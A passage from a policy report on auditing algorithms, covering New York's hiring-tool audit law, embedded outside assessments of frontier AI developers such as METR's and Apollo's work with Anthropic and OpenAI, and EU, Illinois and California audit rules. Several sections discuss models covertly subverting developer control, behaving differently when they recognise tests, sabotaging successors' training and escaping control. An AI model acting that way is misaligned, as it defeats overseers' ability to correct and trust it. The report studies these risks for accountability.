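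Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Nearly all the impact ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, which they consider consistent with employers hiding bad results. But a tool violates the rule if even one of its ratios is below 0.8, as happened in about half of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the auditors may be counting tools instead of ratios. The auditors' accounts of unpublished reports are better evidence of hiding, but nobody has counted those reports.

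### A survey of the wider field

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini studied auditors more broadly for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, before New York began enforcing its law. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithmic audits or was directly relevant to them. They then ran an anonymous survey, which 152 people answered, and interviewed ten leaders in the field.

They made six recommendations. New York's law puts several of them at least partly into practice, so its record gives some idea of how they might work.

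| Recommendation in 2022 | What happened in New York |
|---|---|
| Require independent audits against clearly defined standards. | The city defined the calculation but set no pass mark, and employers judge whether they are covered. |
| Tell people when an algorithm helps decide about them. | Students found 13 notices among 391 employers. |
| Disclose the key parts of audit findings for peer review. | Employers post summaries, but on scattered web pages. |
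| Take account of real harm, with a standard way to report incidents. | Three-quarters of test calls about hiring tools went astray. |
| Involve the people most likely to be harmed. | The law gives applicants no part in the audit. |
| Evaluate auditors, and possibly accredit them. | The city keeps no list of approved auditors. |

Disclosure has the best record of the six. Because the reports were public, researchers found impossible ratios and random test data, and the Comptroller's staff could re-check the department's work. Disclosure helped applicants much less. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Disclosure seems to work when readers have time and expertise, which is a good reason to ask for both full data and a short plain-language summary.

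New York's experience doesn't show whether involving affected people works. They could be most useful before the auditor chooses what to measure. Disabled applicants, for example, might point out that a timed game penalises people who use a screen reader, which a comparison by race and sex would not reveal. But applicants are hard to organise, and an employer could consult a few of them and then ignore what they said. A standard would need to require the auditor to record the problems applicants raised and say which ones the audit tested.

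The survey's weakness is that its respondents work on audits, and many of them stand to gain if the law requires more audits. Their support for disclosure is more persuasive than their support for mandatory audits because disclosure exposes their own work to criticism.

### How common are breaches?

The department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the auditors' accounts and the Comptroller's findings suggest that breaches may be common. None of them had a representative sample. The department depended on a complaints system that didn't work, the auditors met only employers willing to hire them, and the Comptroller's staff re-checked companies that had already published. Wright and colleagues started from a broad list of employers, but couldn't examine the internal practices of those with nothing on their websites.

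The sources agree more closely on why enforcement is weak. Both academic teams blame employers' discretion over whether the law applies, and the Comptroller found that the department did little to check employers' decisions. The academic studies had overlapping aims and shared material, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be. The state auditors are the most useful independent check because they drew on the department's own records and on test calls.

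The city could estimate the number of breaches fairly cheaply. It could pick 100 employers at random from those that advertise jobs in the city and have posted no audit, and make them disclose which tools they use and how. If 30 were breaking the law, the city could be 95% confident that the share among all such employers was between about 21% and 40%. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. Under its previous leadership, the department declined to look for breaches without a complaint, but the new commissioner could reverse that decision without a new law.

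## Outside assessments of frontier AI developers

An auditor of a hiring tool in New York knows what the tool is for and can count whom it selects. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, sell products that have no single purpose. Much of the risk also comes from how the developers themselves build, secure and use their models, so an auditor who tests only the models can miss it.

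### Why the company is the target

People use the same chatbot to draft letters, write software and ask about medicines, and a few try to use it to plan a cyberattack. A limit such as the county's 2% makes sense for only one use at a time, and no single sample of test cases represents every use.

Developers also run many versions of a model at once. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, lists snapshots from training, previews for partners, models adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly clear the public product and miss a riskier version. Even if the model stays the same, the developer can make it more dangerous by connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter.

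Some risks don't involve the public product. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen. Staff may also use a powerful model internally long before its release. The proposal calls it an "abstraction error" to judge a company by one part of it, so it would have auditors assess the whole company.

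Auditors would check whether the company's specific safety and security claims are true, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would examine the models, the software around them, how the company makes decisions and how it uses its computing hardware, since hardware records can reveal undisclosed training runs.

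Most of the evidence for these assessments is confidential, so auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, in a setting where the company can't watch their tests and train its models to pass them. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it.

The reviews would also continue after release. Auditors might examine governance once or twice a year, review each major training run, release or serious incident as it happened, and use automated monitors to track what changes daily. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions were no longer met. The proposal says that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply, but it doesn't supply the criteria and leaves most of that work to others.

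### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They aren't safety grades, since an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level and length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including how it trained the model and whether staff follow its policies |
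| AAL-2, moderate: months | Some internals of key systems; safety documents; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews with staff | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high: years | All models and training data; any process or decision, as it happens; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
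| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Tamper-evident records across the hardware; surprise inspections; the work of several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This would provide little evidence about the company's other models. The proposal estimates that an audit at this level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and recommends the level as a minimum for all frontier AI.

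For the most advanced developers, the paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal, which might cost $1 million or more. Auditors at this level repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a hidden training run.

AAL-3 is meant to catch most deliberate concealment. At this level, someone other than the company has to pay the auditors, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. AAL-4 is for situations in which each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. In January 2026 the proposal described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its guess was that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

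At the end of 2025, outside assessments barely reached the first level. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and tested a model once. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the proposal counts this early review among the first AAL-1 audits. Some staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, and all three organisations have since gained access to developers. They know the practical obstacles well, but they would also benefit if demand for audits grew.

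### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined risks such as deception, hacking and help with planning laboratory work. In early 2026, METR moved from assessing individual model releases to assessing companies' practices. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

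In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports, a point Boero (2026) also stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

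On 16 November, OpenAI described agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor and host | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | Employee-like, for six staff | No veto; narrow redactions |
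| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can't seek redactions just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Model versions and records from that run | OpenAI's general terms |
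| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of selected tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models, test transcripts and safety documents | Editorial control, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Analysis of model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

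Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside assessors employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of that. Transluce, one of the assessors, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

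Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Neither company appears to have given an assessor the power to delay a release, but companies can ask assessors to delay publishing their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September give developers time to fix a problem before an assessor makes it public. This delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a standard should limit its length.

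### What METR has published about Anthropic

The METR reviews are the best evidence so far of what deep access produces. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe in this way. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

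METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. An auditor with a veto over the release would not have had that public record and might have had to use the veto. Instead, METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

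On 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published two more documents. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the staff who worked on the assessment estimated a roughly twofold speed-up for improving models on well-specified tasks.

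Access to the private report made a difference to this finding. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold, according to Brinsa. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private figures. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure like 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

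Readers of METR's assessment can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it had to leave out. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see. METR's terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. Under such terms, even redactions made for a narrow purpose can remove most of a report's support.

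The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report. METR agreed that the models covered, which it calls the "July 15th models", posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

None of the OpenAI pilots appears to have led to a public report by early December, when Transluce was only due to begin.

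### Are these audits?

Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Outside assessments of frontier AI developers have reasonably clear targets, but they vary in the assessor's independence, the expectations stated and the aim of accountability.

All the assessors are separate from the teams that train the models, so they meet the definition's modest test of independence. Gyges (2026) applies a stricter test in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic announced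 its terms a month after Gyges wrote. They include no veto, which meets part of the objection, but access is by invitation and can still end.

Other arrangements raise similar doubts. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug and improve their training, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. This is useful engineering, but it is not an audit. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence.

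METR compared Anthropic's models with claims and a threshold that Anthropic had written, whereas Apollo Research will test claims that Apollo largely wrote. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer must be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. The claims are that training has not rewarded subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have never attempted it during internal use, and that the developer can detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo uses nearly the same list.

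An expectation written by the assessor is harder for a company to tailor to its own results. These four expectations still differ in how easily anyone could check them. It isn't clear how strong a test has to be to count as "strong". The claim about internal use is precise, since one confirmed attempt would refute it, but confirming it is very hard. If assessors read 2,995 randomly chosen sessions out of a million and find no attempt, they can rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, but there could still be 1,000 attempts in the full million. This also assumes they would recognise every attempt they read.

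In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI developers is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good test score may show only that the company trained the model to do well on that test. Companies also rarely make structured claims that an outsider could prove false. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that standards can develop, but developing them is difficult if companies redact most of it.

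OpenAI's September principles would help structure outside assessments. As Constantin describes them, a "safety claim" is a specific assertion that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions. The company would still write the argument and decide what "adequately" means, so assessors must be free to reject claims as badly chosen as well as unproven.

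The assessments are weakest on the consequences of failure. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have promised to hold back a model if an assessor disagrees with the company. Transluce will at least send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have some authority over OpenAI. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to audits, because METR compared a named target with written claims and published its disagreements. These reviews make it harder for Anthropic to overstate its case, though Anthropic still decides what to do about the results.

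METR's access at Anthropic could support most of an audit at assurance level 2 (AAL-2), if METR also repeats the company's tests and confirms which models are in use. Apollo's pilot is long enough for AAL-2 but covers only one kind of risk. Transluce will see documents typical of AAL-2, but over a period typical of AAL-1. None of these assessments is close to AAL-3, under which the auditor can examine anything and the company has no control over the funding.

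### Continuing review or one check before release

Apollo argues for embedded review in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst failures could happen inside the company before release, for example if a model sabotaged the training of its successor. Much also depends on company procedures that tests of a finished model would not show, such as whether monitors cover every internal use of a model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so records of ordinary work can reveal more than further tests. Apollo adds that a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face arose long before development reached the final version that outsiders usually test.

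Apollo conducts outside assessments and would gain from more of them, but readers don't have to trust Apollo to accept its argument. An outside assessor who first sees a model a few weeks before launch clearly can't prevent something that happened during training.

The main objection to embedded assessors is that they depend on the developer they assess. Gujarat's factories could reward a lenient auditor with next year's fee, and an AI developer can reward a lenient assessor with access. Transluce takes no money, but it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027 and hasn't yet settled the details with OpenAI. Access to unreleased models is valuable to any research group, so refusing payment doesn't remove the incentive to stay on good terms with the developer. Assessors who spend months in a developer's office may also adopt its assumptions.

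The developer can also choose what the assessors see. METR sets its own priorities at OpenAI, but the first assessment covers only one training run. If another run went badly, people could read an accurate report from METR and be wrongly reassured.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over awkward testimony. To partly offset that control, Apollo can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will similarly report which requests for access OpenAI refused. These rights are worth including in any standard, though an assessor can only request records it knows about.

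The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and risks inside the company are a main reason for embedding assessors. OpenAI may have good commercial reasons to hide what an unreleased model can do, but it could still let Transluce say whether the model passed a safety test without describing its abilities.

Unlike continuing review, a check before release has the advantage of requiring the company to make a decision. Assessors who watch all year may raise concerns every month without the company ever needing their approval. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

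The two approaches work better together. Embedded assessors could give a written opinion before a company starts a very large training run, lets its staff use a new model widely, or releases it. The company would promise either to wait for the opinion or to publish its reasons for going ahead without it. Assessors who already knew the company could do this faster than newcomers, but they would still have to be quick. METR's review of the August risk report appeared about three months after the report, and few developers would choose to wait that long. An opinion limited to a few claims and written before training starts would be more realistic.

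## What current laws and standards require before a system is used

METR and the other assessors work inside AI companies by invitation, and the companies can stop inviting them. A law can make a check compulsory, but some laws that do so don't require it before release. Legal texts show who must do what and by when, but not whether anyone obeys or whether people are safer as a result. New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of how much a law's requirements can differ from what happens in practice.

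The table compares four sets of rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers the largest frontier developers. Canadian federal departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard, and companies pay for a certificate showing that they meet it.

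| | EU AI Act | Illinois | Canada | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before sale or first use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Every year from 2028 | Before launch | Whenever the organisation asks |
| Who checks | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | A third party that the developer hires | The department, plus peer reviewers for most systems | A certification body that the organisation hires |
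| Against what | The Act's requirements, with error limits that the provider chooses | The Act and the developer's own safety framework | The directive and a questionnaire about impact | Requirements for a management system |
| Access | For a notified body: documents, data and, as a last resort, the model | All "reasonably necessary" materials, under security rules | Whatever the department supplies | Documents, records and staff |
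| What the public sees | A database entry for most stand-alone systems | A summary and a redacted report | The impact assessment and the review's findings | Usually just the certificate |
| After a failure | No lawful sale; fines and withdrawal | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Action within government | No certificate |

### How a high-risk system reaches the European market

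Suppose the hypothetical county were a European municipality buying the same benefit tool. The vendor, which the Act calls the provider, would first decide whether the tool is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone uses that are normally high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Others include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, is also high-risk if the product itself needs an outside assessment.

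A provider can conclude that a listed tool isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work and doesn't profile anyone. The provider has to document its reasons, but nobody has to approve them first.

If the tool is high-risk, it must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the buyer, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, which is close to the county's rule about setting a limit in advance.

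But the provider chooses the thresholds and doesn't have to publish them. A vendor that set a single 2% limit on wrongful rejections across all applicants could pass the county's tool, even though the tool wrongly rejects 6% of eligible Spanish speakers. The Act also requires the provider to examine its data for bias, which may or may not reveal the problem.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which the provider does alone for every use in Annex III except biometrics, under a procedure called internal control. Its staff check that the company's quality management system meets the Act, that the technical documentation shows the tool meets the requirements, and that the development process matches the documentation. The procedure does not stop engineers from checking their own work, so it may not count as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' definition. European providers will assess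 their own hiring tools this way, although New York City requires an independent auditor for such tools.

The rules for biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions, are stricter. A provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards written for the Act) or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise it must hire a notified body. AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment the product already needs, so the notified body that examines a medical device also examines the AI inside it.

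A notified body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and may not have helped design the system. It reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can see the training and test data where necessary. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. If all other checks prove insufficient, it can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. These duties go well beyond what European law required of TÜV Rheinland in the PIP case. But the provider still chooses and pays the notified body, and a body that is easily satisfied by paperwork doesn't have to run any tests.

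After a successful assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and, if it is one of the stand-alone systems that must be registered, as most are, enters it in an EU database. The database entry describes the system and its purpose but doesn't include the thresholds or detailed test results. The municipality must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

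A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If national authorities find that a system breaks the rules, they can order the provider to fix or withdraw it. They can also impose a fine of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover for the largest companies.

### What harmonised standards add

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define one. Harmonised standards could make such requirements specific enough to check. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write these standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether each standard accurately reflects the Act and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

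From then on, a system that conforms to the standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission's request for the standards, this presumption covers only the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard addresses. A provider may meet the requirements another way, but must then show that its way works. In Cen and Alur's terms, the auditor starts by assuming that a provider that follows the standard complies, and an authority that disagrees must produce the evidence. A vague harmonised standard could therefore do harm, because a provider could earn the presumption without proving much.

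EN 18286, published in July 2026, is the first standard written for the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management systems of AI providers in any sector. According to the tracking site Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, a duty under Article 17 of the Act. It doesn't specify how many wrongful rejections by the vendor's benefit tool are too many. Standards on the systems themselves are taking longer. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the cybersecurity standard as an unpublished draft, with publication planned for January 2027.

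New standards will reduce outside checks on biometric systems, because a provider that fully applies them can assess itself instead of hiring a notified body. This is defensible only if the standards are specific enough for an authority to catch a wrong self-assessment later.

Much depends on who writes the standards and how carefully they do it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process for writing them is. A presentation published by the Council of the European Union mentions a special task group to involve more stakeholders.

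CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the two bodies can skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry has a positive outcome, and deal with the comments in the next edition. They call this exceptional and temporary, and national members and stakeholders can still comment during the enquiry. But a provider could gain the presumption of conformity from a first edition whose faults commenters had already pointed out.

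### Arguments about the European delay

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. According to the Council of the European Union, it later extended the deadline to August 2026, the month when the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to begin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the duties. The trade association Leaseurope reports that they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. This gives providers of stand-alone systems 16 more months and makers of products, who already had until August 2027, another 12.

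According to the regulation's second recital, the reasons were that standards and national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a good argument in the case of biometric systems and regulated products, because a provider that needs a certificate can't lawfully sell its system if no notified body is ready to assess it. Companies that assess their own systems would also have had to guess what authorities would accept, and perhaps redo the work once the standards were published.

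The argument is weaker for hiring, credit and benefit tools. Their providers don't need a notified body, and they can choose an error limit, test the tool against it and record the result without a European standard. People who apply for jobs or loans have to wait another 16 months for the Act to require those tests.

Under the 2024 Act, a system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by a deadline in 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the cut-off for existing systems moves with the start date, a private employer could keep using a hiring tool launched in November 2027 for years without the provider ever assessing it.

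The EU could have kept the original date for the duty to set limits and test against them, and postponed only the parts that depend on notified bodies or standards. It did at least choose fixed dates. The original proposal, described in a document on the Austrian Parliament's website, would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, so anyone who slowed down a standard might also have delayed the law. Fixed dates remove this incentive but don't guarantee that the standards will be ready.

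The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the change, explains that the Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to the EU's machinery rules, with a target date of August 2028.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent third-party audits of frontier AI developers. DLA Piper (2026) overlooks New York City's third-party audit requirement when it calls SB 315 the only US AI law with one. The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

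The audit duty begins a year later. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect model weights and manage internal use. Each year, an auditor checks whether the company has complied with this part of the Act, which includes following its own framework.

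The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly defined this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company whose chatbot discriminates or encourages emotional dependence.

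Each company also writes its own thresholds. A developer that promises strict tests and skips one can fail an audit that a developer with a vaguer framework passes. Because breaking the framework can lead to a fine, lawyers have reason to prefer verbs like "consider", which badly weakened the DNA-software standard.

The independence rules bar the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The company may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The company also chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, as Gujarat's factories could.

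The auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. This is an improvement on access that depends on the company's invitation. The company can still restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on its premises. The Act does not expressly give auditors a right to run their own tests on a model.

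In the report, the auditor states whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must also disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy, and if they request the report, they are entitled only to a version with redactions. Yet another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

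The timing of the audit does not depend on when a company releases a model. If an auditor finishes in January 2029 and the company releases a new model in February, the next auditor may not look at that release until 2030, when the company may already have replaced the model. The auditor can establish that the company skipped a step before launch, but only long after people have started using the model.

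The transparency report is the duty closest to a check before release. A developer must publish one before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish all this at launch, so outsiders may have no time to object.

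Only the state's attorney general can seek fines for skipping the audit or not following the framework. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the audit duty covers. The Act gives nobody the power to stop a release because of a bad audit. From 2027, large developers will need a current disclosure statement on file to operate in Illinois, and a state agency can fine them $1,000 a day for not filing one, but the statement only identifies their owners, offices and contacts.

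### Whether a law can create a profession

The Illinois Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". One could reasonably object that the profession needed to do these audits doesn't exist yet. Accountants have such standards, but nobody has agreed on equivalents for frontier AI, and few outside groups have the necessary expertise.

The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to the state's proposed register of AI auditors. According to the hearing summary on Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative called the bill "premature" because the field lacked objective standards, and warned that a register without them would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". Businesses that may have to pay for audits have an interest in making this argument, but Gerchick and colleagues' findings about New York's audits support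 it.

The usual reply is that few people will train as frontier AI auditors, and few firms will hire them, until somebody has to buy the service. Illinois left almost 18 months between signing the Act and starting the audit duty. The head of the Transparency Coalition, a supporter of the California bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements, which businesses now couldn't do without.

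New York's experience suggests that demand brings auditors into the market but doesn't necessarily lead them to agree on methods, since some produced their test data with a random-number generator. Illinois names no body to write audit standards or inspect auditors' work. The market will also be small, because few companies train models this large. An auditor that loses one client may therefore lose a large part of its income, which makes a lenient report more tempting. Illinois was right not to wait for the profession to mature, but it should have arranged for someone to write the standards before 2028.

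### California's rules for auditors

California did the opposite, passing rules for auditors without requiring anyone to have an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, argued that AI needs more oversight as the public learns about its risks.

The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A verification organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the company controls the organisation, and whether the organisation depends on the company for its operations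 or management.

An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission to write two levels of standards for assessing AI systems, a minimum and a more demanding one. Legislators dropped the commission from the enacted law. Instead, the agency sets criteria for auditors and takes account of existing standards.

An earlier draft also defined a covered audit as one that assesses whether a system "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" necessary to comply with state law. In the final version, a covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs for compliance. Auditors can examine those without testing the AI itself. TÜV Rheinland missed the silicone in PIP's implants because it examined the company's processes without testing the implants.

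Another change improved the bill by limiting how far certification protects a company in court. In early drafts, a company sued for harm from its AI could have used certification by a state-approved private body as a defence. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company can therefore get some credit for a good audit without being immune from liability if the audit was weak.

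The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains the most detailed definition of independence in any of these American laws:

- An auditor can't take a job if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship.
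- An auditor can't evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the client.
- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the client while working on the audit.
- People who worked for the client on the subject of the audit have to wait 12 months before auditing it.

The second rule addresses the New York auditors who sell advice on redesigning a tool and then audit it. The third rule is weaker than it was in earlier drafts, which would have barred an auditor from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules on independence instead, which may help large accounting firms enter the market.

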